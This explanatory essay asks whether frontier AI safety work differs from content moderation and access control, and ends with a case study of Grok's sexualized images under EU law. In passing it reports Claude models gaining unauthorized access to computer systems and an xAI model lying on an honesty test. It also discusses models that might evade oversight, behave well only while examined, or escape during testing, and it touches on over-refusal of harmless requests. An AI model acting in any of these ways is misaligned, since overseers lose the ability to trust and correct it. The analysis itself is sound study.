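# Whether safety work on advanced AI differs from content moderation and access control

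## What moderation, access control and frontier safety work are

Companies that run AI chatbots moderate content and control access. Content moderation uses rules, filters and staff to control what a product may show or produce. Access control determines who may use a system, for what and on which terms. Social networks, banks and game publishers did both long before chatbots existed. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known), also do what they call frontier safety work. This work aims to reduce catastrophic risk, meaning mass death, vast damage or loss of control over AI. Much of it uses the same filters and account checks as moderation and access control, which is why critics doubt that it is a separate activity.

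### One request through a chatbot

Companies that run commercial chatbots make some decisions about a user's account before the user asks a question. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bans some users for signing up from a country it does not serve, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, estimates each user's age from how long the account has existed, the hours when its owner is active, patterns of use and the age the user gave, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). If the estimate is under 18, or the company cannot tell, ChatGPT withholds gore, sexual or violent role play and depictions of self-harm. An adult restricted by mistake can verify their age by sending a selfie to an identity-checking service. Checks are stricter for riskier work. In its trusted access program for cybersecurity, which gives vetted users a model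 with fewer safeguards, OpenAI looks at an individual's subscription plan, identity verification and hardware security keys, according to its *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*.

Every later step depends on the usage policy, a written list of what users may not do. OpenAI's policy bans threats, weapons development and attempts to get around the company's safeguards, among many other things (*Our commitment to community safety*, 2026).

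A classifier, a separate AI system that flags or blocks certain requests or answers, then screens the question. Engineers traditionally build one by labeling thousands of examples as safe or unsafe and training a small model to reproduce the labels. The model scores each new text, and the company acts on scores above a threshold it chooses. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each for a different kind of harm. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when a classifier flags a probable attempt to write spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer. In a narrow set of cases, the system stops the answer altogether.

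A question that passes the first classifier reaches a model with refusal training, meaning the developer has trained it to decline certain requests. This training has to teach distinctions that a list of forbidden words could not capture. For example, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to discuss violence for historical or educational purposes without giving operational detail, so it should explain why a munitions ship blew up but decline to give instructions for making explosives. Some users look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to answer despite its safeguards. Partly for that reason, many companies use a second classifier to check the answer before the user sees it.

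Each filter can make a chatbot less useful. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 1,250 conversations about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, using prompts that annotators wrote for the study. It compared applying a Microsoft filter to the questions, the answers, or both. Filtering only the answers left users with the most useful replies, apparently because the model dealt safely with many questions that a question filter would have blocked. Filtering both blocked more harmful text. If a chatbot can also take actions, such as running commands, an answer filter cannot prevent those it takes before the check.

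The company also keeps records, since some patterns show up only across many messages. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and searches the summaries for problems across an account. When OpenAI's automated systems flag a conversation, trained staff read it in context. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case for investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. The threshold for notifying the police is hard to set. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user after its misuse scans detected her account, but it did not tell the police. Canadian police allege that she killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge eight months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

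According to its *System Trust and Reporting*, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The bans cover breaches of commercial terms and regional rules as well as harmful requests. These figures are a poor guide to how often Anthropic bans accounts by mistake, because someone who opens fake accounts in bulk has little reason to appeal, and an innocent user may switch to a competitor instead of appealing.

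### Why most flagged requests are harmless

A filter can fail by flagging a harmless request (a false positive) or by letting a dangerous one through (a false negative). If a chatbot receives one million requests, 100 of them dangerous, a filter that catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will miss 5 dangerous requests and flag 9,999 harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
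|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Let through | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,094 flagged requests, 95 are dangerous, and another five dangerous requests get through. If each flagged request came from a different person, more than 99% of the people flagged would be innocent.

The reason is easy to see in symbols. Let $p$ be the share of requests that are dangerous, $r$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it flags. Then the share of flags that are correct, which statisticians call precision, is

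$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

When $p$ is one in ten thousand, the second term of the denominator is much larger than the first. Catching every dangerous request would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while cutting the false-positive rate $f$ from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to almost 9%. Engineers therefore have good reason to worry more about $f$ than about $r$. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a paper on safety classifiers, describes the false-positive rate required for deployment as "often below 1%".

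Testing can hide this problem because many test sets contain as many harmful examples as harmless ones. On such a set, the filter above would have a precision of 99%. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, therefore also estimates precision when 1%, 5% and 10% of messages are harmful. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) covers filters against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read. One detector's precision was 89% when one input in ten was an attack, 43% at one in a hundred and 7% at one in a thousand.

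One remedy is to filter twice. If a second filter with the same error rates checked the 10,094 flagged requests, and its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, about 90 dangerous and 100 harmless requests would remain. Precision would rise to 47%, but five more dangerous requests would be missed. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because if the first filter flags a toxicologist's harmless question, the second probably will too.

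How much error a company should accept depends on the stakes, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) argues about defenses against AI-assisted fraud. The filter in the example stops about 105 harmless requests for each dangerous one. That many mistakes would be unreasonable for blocking a coarse joke, but could be acceptable for blocking a request that might really lead to a biological weapon, provided that the people wrongly stopped lose only an answer and not their accounts.

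### The ordinary business reasons

A company could want moderation and access control without considering catastrophe, for example to limit its liability. *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content* reported that when OpenAI introduced age prediction, it faced several wrongful-death lawsuits and a US Federal Trade Commission investigation into how its chatbots affect children. Age prediction also had a commercial benefit, because it would let the company offer an "adult mode". Online safety laws impose further duties, and OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* has entries for the laws of Britain, Australia and Brazil.

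Platforms also have to consider their business partners. Advertisers tend to avoid appearing beside obscene or hateful material, and Apple and Google can remove apps that break their app stores' content rules.

Companies also limit use because computing capacity is scarce and every answer takes time on expensive chips. They cap how much each customer can use and charge more for higher caps. They also guard against distillation, in which a competitor collects enough of a model's answers to train a cheaper model on them. A refusal or a locked account is therefore weak evidence of why the company acted.

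### What frontier safety frameworks add on paper

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for finding and managing severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research group that studies dangerous abilities in AI, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report it updates from time to time. The original 2024 version covered three companies, and the December 2025 version covered twelve. Some of the policies have changed since then, including Anthropic's.

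Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its protection. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model at High, and also during development for one at Critical, whether or not it plans a release. Moderation differs in that it responds to material someone has requested or posted, whereas a model can cross a capability threshold before it has any customers.

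The testing also differs. A moderation team tests the product as users will get it, with the filters on. Developers measuring a dangerous ability try to keep the model's refusals from hiding it. OpenAI tests a version with almost no safety refusals, and Anthropic's policy, as included in METR's comparison, committed to testing without safety training that could mask what a model can do. METR found commitments to draw out a model's full abilities in seven frameworks.

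Eleven frameworks cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers, logs or bans. Magic, a company that builds coding models, says its other protections generally depend on keeping the weights in its possession. Google DeepMind recommends stronger security for more dangerous models, using a scheme based on work by the research organization RAND. It recommends level 2 for models that give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and level 4 for models that can fully automate AI research, though it adds that the whole field must adopt level 4 together. Some security measures also have a commercial motive. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lists protection against distillation among its measures, which protects its revenue as well as the public.

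Deployment safeguards appear in all twelve and look the most like moderation. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a dangerous ability from causing harm. Amazon's examples include "input and output moderation systems".

Finally, nine frameworks give conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, commits to pausing further work on a model's capabilities if it cannot secure the model well enough. The conditions leave room for discretion. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.

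Frontier safety frameworks differ widely. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, has a framework with no capability thresholds or halting conditions, according to METR. The harms it covers include malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and most of them would be familiar to a trust-and-safety team at a social network. xAI's threshold for biology and chemistry is that its model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, which measures how well the refusals work but not how dangerous the model would be without them.

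### Misuse and misalignment

Frontier developers worry about two kinds of danger, misuse and misalignment, which call for different tools. Misuse is harm done by a person using a model. OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since it began publishing reports on such abuse in February 2024, and that most bad actors were using AI to speed up old methods, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. Misalignment occurs when a model pursues aims or takes actions its developer did not intend. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and it later announced changes to its alignment and security work.

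Moderation tools work much better against people misusing a model than against a misaligned model. Banning a scammer's account at least slows the scammer down. If a model breaks into a computer while carrying out an innocent task, there is no culprit to ban, and an input classifier has no suspicious request to flag. Google DeepMind has a separate set of exploratory thresholds for misalignment, based on whether a model understands its situation and can evade oversight well enough to undermine human control. Most companies' frameworks cover this in less detail. METR's table of the threats each company covers lists only cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons for Meta and G42. So a large share of frontier safety, as companies have written it down, concerns people asking a model for things they should not have, which moderation also deals with every day.

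### One classifier, many policies

The overlap extends to the software. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that, unlike older classifiers, it takes a written policy along with the text to be judged, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. Users can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the classifier. A gaming forum might use it to find posts about cheating, and a review site to find fake reviews. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) works through a spam policy with definitions, severity levels and examples of what does and does not break the rules.

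OpenAI developed the method for its own products, where a tool called Safety Reasoner checks generated images and the output of the video model Sora 2. For both self-harm and biology, small, fast classifiers pick out relevant conversations for Safety Reasoner to review. In some launches, this kind of reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power. A company can use the same reasoning classifier to block obscene stories or instructions for making weapons, depending on the policy it supplies.

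## The dispute over the word "safety" and seven tests

Much of the disagreement about frontier safety is over the word "safety", which several groups were already using. Trust and safety teams at social networks deal with "basically unwanted content and behavior", David Sullivan told Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Researchers who feared superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) used "AI safety" to mean keeping such systems from harming humanity. Lin, Sun and Shroff trace that usage to the mid-2000s in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) and describe how it widened until the 2025 International AI Safety Report applied the term to malicious use as well. They would rather keep "safety" for unintended harm and call defense against deliberate attackers "security". By their definition, stopping a terrorist from jailbreaking a chatbot is security work, and so is much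 of what frontier safety frameworks contain.

Two people can agree on how a chatbot's filters work and still disagree about whether they count as safety work. Some think frontier safety is content moderation under another name, some that the two are distinct, and some that they differ only in degree.

### The case that they are the same

From the outside, safety work on advanced AI does look the same as content moderation and access control. A chatbot may refuse both to write an erotic story and to explain how to make a plague, and give much the same justification each time. Critics on AI researchers' own forums suspect that similar teams use similar techniques to produce both refusals. *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI team, compares AI safety work there to racing through the last fifteen years of social networks' content decisions.

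Jessica Dai makes a more ambitious argument in The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, where she calls much alignment work "product development in disguise". Alignment is the attempt to make models pursue the aims that people intend, and it ought to be the part of safety least like moderation. Companies align chatbots largely by training them on preferences. The model writes two answers to a question, and a person or another AI picks the one that is more helpful, harmless and honest. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer uses its predictions to train the chatbot. Dai points out that companies have long done something similar with focus groups.

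Dai gives two reasons for doubting that this training prevents catastrophes. First, it is easier to choose values that make a product generally useful than values that would rule out disaster, so a company under commercial pressure will choose the useful ones. Second, the training changes how a chatbot sounds more than what it can do, although dangerous abilities were the original worry. For example, ChatGPT and Claude are trained against slurs, but when asked to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, both described a shy, studious "Mei". Dai's complaint is that the main directions of alignment research happen to be so well suited to building better products. Dai does not accuse the researchers of bad faith, and allows that their methods may help with some harms.

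Later developments fit this account. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a training method, introduced with GPT-5, that teaches the model to answer as helpfully as possible within safety limits instead of just refusing. A question about the energy needed to ignite a firework could come from someone planning a display or someone building a bomb, and a flat refusal fails the person planning the display. According to OpenAI, the method improves both safety and helpfulness, as one would expect if the two were largely one job. *What just happened?*, a history of the field, argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance the leading companies' models that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning.

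Still, the coincidence that troubles Dai is weaker evidence than it seems. A method can serve both the product and the public, just as working brakes help sell cars and prevent crashes, so its commercial value doesn't show whether it would prevent a catastrophe. Dai's argument also doesn't cover the parts of frontier safety frameworks that do nothing to make a chatbot more pleasant to talk to, such as testing a model with its refusals removed, guarding its weights and setting conditions for halting development.

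The claim about shared teams and tools is only partly right. Other forum writers reply that the people who write content rules are mostly not the people who study long-term risks, although the rule-writers use methods that the risk researchers invented. Neither side offers much evidence beyond personal acquaintance. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested the tools directly by running filters built for chatbots on posts from the social network Bluesky, under Bluesky's own rules. A Meta filter tuned to a fixed list of harms did worse than the general-purpose model it came from. A filter that accepts different policies caught most of the offending posts but also flagged too many harmless ones. Moderation and safety teams may therefore share a technique but be unable to use each other's finished filters.

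### The case that they are distinct

Paul Christiano, who once led the alignment team at OpenAI, defines alignment in a way that separates it from content moderation. By his definition, an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its designer wants, which leaves open what the designer ought to want. A company that had completely solved alignment could build a prudish chatbot or an obscene one, and both would be aligned. Whether a chatbot should write erotica or discuss abortion is a question for companies, customers and legislators, and a person can disagree with a company's answer without thinking less of the research that made it enforceable.

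Christiano worried in a 2022 post that the public would not distinguish between these. If companies present "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems" as the great successes of alignment, people annoyed by those systems may turn against alignment itself, including the work meant to stop AI from killing everyone. Other writers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much research on extinction risks, are harsher and call the public censorship of chatbots "safety theater". They argue that a company that builds a model capable of harm and then blocks the harmful output is mainly protecting itself from liability and should say so. They also fear that hiding bad outputs conceals faults that someone ought to fix. At the time, the evidence for a backlash was mostly a handful of Twitter posts, but some politicians have since attacked AI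 safety as censorship.

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, instead separate alignment from what they call capability control, which sets hard limits on what a model may do. Alignment depends on context, since an answer that is fine in a classroom may be wrong elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control makes no exceptions for context. For example, a model should not give detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, whoever asks and for whatever reason. Siddiqui and colleagues also distinguish suppressing an ability from removing it. Filters and refusal training only suppress it, so a determined attacker can recover it. Leaving the relevant material out of the training data, or training the model to forget it, is supposed to remove the ability, though researchers have found traces can survive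 and re-emerge.

The second distinction reflects a difference in what the two kinds of work need. Moderation succeeds if the product does not show the material. But if an ability could help to kill thousands of people, it is much better for the model to lack it than to suppress it, because anyone who steals the weights also gets the suppressed ability. Yet Siddiqui and colleagues include filters on questions and answers among their methods of control. The two kinds of work can therefore use the same method while differing in their goal and standard of success, and someone who sees only the filter may not be able to tell which goal it serves.

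Christiano's definition has a larger gap. It separates moderation from work on misalignment, but frontier safety frameworks mostly cover misuse, where the danger is that a model does what its user wants. To prevent misuse, a company has to decide which requests to refuse and whom to trust, and Christiano sets those decisions aside as policy. So the definition leaves open whether blocking requests for help with weapons is just a more serious kind of moderation.

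Some people who insist on the distinction also concede much of Dai's case. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* argues that training today's products to behave well is a different problem from controlling systems that could correctly believe they can defeat all of humanity, and that only a tiny fraction of the field works on the second problem. Its author and Dai largely agree about what companies do when they say they are working on alignment. The remaining dispute is over how much other work exists, and whether lessons from today's products will carry over to far more capable systems, which would also make product work preparation for the harder problem.

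### The case that they are continuous

Stephen Casper, replying to Christiano, accepts the warning about a backlash but denies that work on extinction risks is separate from work on present-day systems, and expects many lessons to carry over. Making self-driving cars safe would require better ways to detect and handle unusual situations. Recommender systems would have to learn what people actually want rather than what they seem to want. Laws against discriminatory AI or the misuse of image generators would have to define harm and provide remedies, and the resulting bureaucracy might also slow the release of more dangerous systems. Casper adds that present harms matter in themselves and that people who work on them are natural allies.

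Casper and Christiano also disagree about what causes hostility to AI safety. Casper thinks it is "overwhelmingly clear" that the larger cause is safety researchers' neglect of present-day problems, but his only evidence is private conversations. A commenter replied that the engineers who build AI see many critics of bias as scolds, so safety researchers would gain influence by keeping their distance from those critics. Each explanation probably applies to a different audience.

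Researchers in AI safety and in AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as discrimination, mostly collaborate within their own field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined co-authorship across 6,442 papers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. However, about half of the authors with two or more papers had work that matched keywords from both fields. According to Roytburg and Miller, ethics researchers complain that speculative disasters draw money and attention from people whom AI is already harming, while engineers find calls for justice hard to turn into changes to a model. Tech Policy Press' *What the AI safety debate can learn from the techlash* argues that a similar gap separates AI safety from the trust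 and safety profession, and that lessons from social media are going unused.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend continuity. They count a research project as AI safety "just in case it is aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from developing or using AI, which includes work on both biased hiring tools and AI takeover. They argue that a language model produces hate speech and bomb instructions for the same reason, because its training text contained such things, and that a definition separating the two hides their common cause. They also argue that a field restricted to future catastrophes will miss some of the best ways to reduce harm and exclude experts whose knowledge might bear on catastrophes too.

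Harding and Kirk-Giannini also warn about safetywashing, which means presenting ordinary product or capability work as progress on safety. Other researchers have tried to measure it. If safety means only the prevention of future catastrophes, a developer can talk about safety constantly while resisting rules about the products it sells now. That concern is fair, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not discuss the risk that a broad definition also allows safetywashing, by letting a company count every obscene joke it blocks as a contribution to safety.

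They answer the worry that their definition would take resources away from work on catastrophes. Such work would lose only its automatic priority, they say, and would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it would not. But a reader who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten will rank the projects very differently from one who puts it at one in a million, and a definition cannot show which of them is right. Problems with the same cause also do not necessarily have the same remedy. The theft of a model's weights matters a great deal if the model can help to make a weapon, but hardly at all if the worst it can do is insult people.

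### Whether a model can be safe by itself

All three positions tend to assume that a company can make its model safe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, deny this for most kinds of misuse. Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline, and the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. So a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, most questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary biology questions, and a propagandist can ask for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context later.

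Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defenses against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners, for example, stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They also think it is far easier to identify a malicious account afterward, from hundreds of questions, than to judge each question as it arrives. On this view, account monitoring deserves more credit than refusal training, even though monitoring looks more like the work of an ordinary platform.

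Narayanan and Kapoor limit the argument to misuse and allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then withdrew the example because a model cannot determine whether the person consented. Many developers block all nudity instead, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept as a reasonable tradeoff because users lose much less when a model refuses every nude image than when it refuses every email. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting called the Columbia Convening, likewise holds that nobody can establish that an AI system is safe without considering its intended use.

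Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes elsewhere, and that blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful. This seems right, and the phishing case suggests when each might make sense. Context matters most when a harmful request looks like thousands of innocent ones. It matters less when someone requests a detailed protocol for making a virus deadlier, because few people have an innocent reason to want one. Context also offers little help against a model that causes harm without being asked to, a danger that Narayanan and Kapoor did not set out to address.

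### Seven working tests

None of these arguments settles whether a particular filter, delay or account check belongs with moderation or with frontier safety. The seven questions below are a way to compare cases. The list is new and has no official standing, though most of the questions are adapted from arguments in the works above or related ones.

1. Could the harm be catastrophic?
2. Can the danger come from the model itself, and not only from its users?
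3. Does the measure act before public release?
4. Does it rest on measured ability, and on claims that could turn out to be false?
5. Does it bind the developer when compliance is costly?
6. Can outsiders check it?
7. Would business motives alone have produced it?

A "yes" to any of the first six tests, or a "no" to the seventh, is a reason to call a measure frontier safety. The tests are not equally important and do not add up to a score.

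Severity is the first test because the frameworks begin with it, but it can miss harm that accumulates from many small injuries. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, objects that most frontier frameworks have no threshold for discrimination, so no amount of it obliges a company to act. NVIDIA is an exception, since its framework sends cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee. Silva also used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers and found that safety's share of them rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. The gap partly reflects the sorting, because Silva's definitions assigned discrimination to ethics and gave each paper a single label, but the objection to the frameworks does not depend on that count. The severity test can also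 make a trivial measure seem important because its subject is grave, as when a filter on biological weapons may block little except students' homework.

The question of where the danger comes from draws on Lin and colleagues' distinction between accident and attack, and on a table in *AI Safety Part I* that Stamos uses to teach a Stanford course. The table sorts risks by who causes the harm, and puts a human using AI as a tool under misuse and trust and safety. For the break-ins by Anthropic's models, the answer is a clear "yes". But this test would class help with a biological weapon as only moderation, since a person has to ask for it. It also handles mixed cases badly, such as prompt injection, where an attacker plants an instruction and the model carries it out against its user's wishes.

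*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) is the main source on the timing of a measure. Regulators usually let a company build a product and test it before release, on the assumption that a fault such as a bad brake line endangers nobody until the product is in use. Korzekwa argues that an advanced AI could do serious harm while its developer is still training or testing it, for instance by escaping onto other computers. Passing a test may also prove little. In one experiment with simulated evolution, a researcher used a separate test environment to find and remove every organism that reproduced faster than its parent, but the organisms evolved to recognize that environment and stop reproducing there. METR lists the timing of tests, including tests during training, among the common elements of frontier safety policies. However, acting early does not prove special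 concern about catastrophe, since toy makers also test their products before selling them. Judging a measure by its timing also undervalues the account monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, which can begin only once a model has users.

*Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post, is one source of the demand for claims that could fail. If no result would lead a company to call its model unsafe, then calling it safe conveys no information. A commenter objected that a metal rod in a car is equally strong whether or not a standard for such rods exists. That is true, but a buyer without a standard has much less reason to trust the rod, and the test is about reasons for trust. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue for measuring marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people could already do with search engines and older models. They praise an OpenAI study of biological threats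 for comparing its model with the internet, but fault it for measuring only access to information, when an attacker would also need a laboratory, materials and equipment. Results go out of date as models improve. The test also favors dangers that someone knows how to measure, and a model that behaves well only while being examined would pass it.

Whether a measure binds the developer matters because companies have reasons not to test their own models too thoroughly. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a developer who builds the strongest possible hacking system on top of its own model, and finds that it works, must either hold the model back or admit to knowingly releasing something that can be used for attacks, so it is more comfortable never to run the experiment. A commitment that holds even when it delays a launch is therefore better evidence than one the developer can waive. But a measure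 can also be burdensome because it is clumsy, and one that demands little may be excellent. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that much of the usefulness models lose in safety training comes from crude restrictions that make them refuse harmless requests.

The same conflict of interest creates a need for outside checking. METR found that frontier policies commonly promise some form of internal and external oversight, and Narayanan and Kapoor want third parties to lead red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They caution that outsiders have interests too. Until about 2024, much of the evidence on AI and biological weapons came from groups that depended on a few effective altruist funders. This test penalizes justified secrecy, since publishing exactly how a weapons filter works would help people evade it. It also rewards anything easy to count, such as the number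 of banned accounts, even if that number is a poor measure of danger.

The test of business motives restates Dai's suspicion as a question. It is the hardest of the seven to apply, because applying it means judging what a company would have done if it cared only about profit. A catastrophe would be terrible for business, so a sufficiently farsighted profit-seeker might do everything that a conscientious developer does. The test works best on measures with an obvious commercial use, such as a filter that keeps a chatbot from embarrassing corporate customers. A commercial motive is enough to explain that filter, but the filter could still block a request that would have led to a catastrophe.

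## Grok's sexual images and the laws on each kind of harm

The sexual images that Grok produced around January 2026 are a clear case of failed content moderation. Grok is the chatbot made by xAI, which at the time also owned the social network X. It has a public account there, and the pictures people request from that account appear on X for anyone to see. Grok's image tools became available to all users in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit that Rankin (2026) describes in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Users soon began asking Grok to alter other people's photos so that the people in them, some of them children, appeared undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses.

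Requests surged on December 31, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues at The New York Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Their deliberately cautious estimate was 1.8 million. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualized, which implies about three million in total. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, which scales up to about 23,000.

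Because the count was only 101, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of "sexualized" matters more than this sampling error. The Center included anyone in underwear or swimwear, so its 23,000 images are not all child sexual abuse material in the legal sense, although some commentators describe them that way. Neither team could tell from a picture whether an adult had consented. The numbers would still be large after any reasonable correction. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

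On January 8, X limited image generation to paying users. This reduced the volume, but Virginia argued in its complaint that it "simply made that generation profitable". About a week later, X said that nobody could use Grok's account on X to create images of real people in revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still supplied leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website continued to make sexual content in private.

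Governments reacted quickly at first. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation on January 12. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed two days later and soon sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. The European Commission, the European Union's executive, opened its own case on January 26 and wrote in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risks "seem to have materialised". Penalties have taken much longer. The European case was still open in early December, and Virginia and Oregon did not sue until November 23.

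The company, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames "bad actors" who misused the tool. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, its first suit against a user, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Virginia blames Grok's design. According to Rankin, its complaint cites the instructions xAI had published for Grok, which told the model to "assume good intent" and said words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. Both accounts can be true, since users made the requests and the company decided how much Grok would supply. OpenAI and Google already blocked requests to undress people, though users sometimes got around the blocks. xAI could therefore have prevented most of this with ordinary moderation, without a research breakthrough.

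### What xAI's own framework covered

xAI had a frontier safety framework throughout. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), last updated that August, covers two major categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. Undressing a stranger is malicious use in the everyday sense. But xAI's threshold for malicious use concerned only restricted questions about biology and chemistry. For loss of control, the measure was how often the model lies in a test called MASK, and the limit was half the time. Grok could have posted any number of sexual images without reaching either threshold.

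xAI did not follow its framework strictly, even on the subjects it covered. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that a week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the honesty test. xAI answered that the model was weaker than its flagship and that few people would use it as a general assistant.

At the end of December 2025, as the flood of images began, the company replaced this policy with xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). It kept the same two categories and said they included catastrophic risk as California defines it. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), the team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users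 at 83.5 million by the end of that year.

A later revision, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), emphasizes malicious use and jailbreaks. That is closer to what went wrong in January, but most users then didn't need a jailbreak because Grok complied with plain requests.

### European law on content

Two European laws now apply to Grok's sexual images. The older one, the Digital Services Act, regulates online platforms and puts its heaviest duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. Each year these platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to minors. They must also reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

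This law should have caught the problem early. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a system related to it. If that is correct, the problem was missed partly because the reports were too narrow, and auditing a risk report is of little use if the company can omit its riskiest product.

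Lawmakers added the newer law, a ban on "nudification" tools, to the EU's AI Act in July 2026, and it has applied since December 2. It covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, as well as systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a company breaks the ban if it offers a system intended for this purpose, or if it offers a general system from which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without adequate safeguards to prevent it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

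The second route matters most here because Grok is a general chatbot, not a dedicated nudification app. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which gives the official reasons for the amendment, lists examples of suitable safeguards, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on requests and answers, limits on use, and ways for people to report abuse. Nearly all of these are also standard ways to prevent AI systems from helping with weapons. European law has therefore made moderation tools a condition of selling a general AI system, so a company must consider them before release, much as it would under a frontier safety framework.

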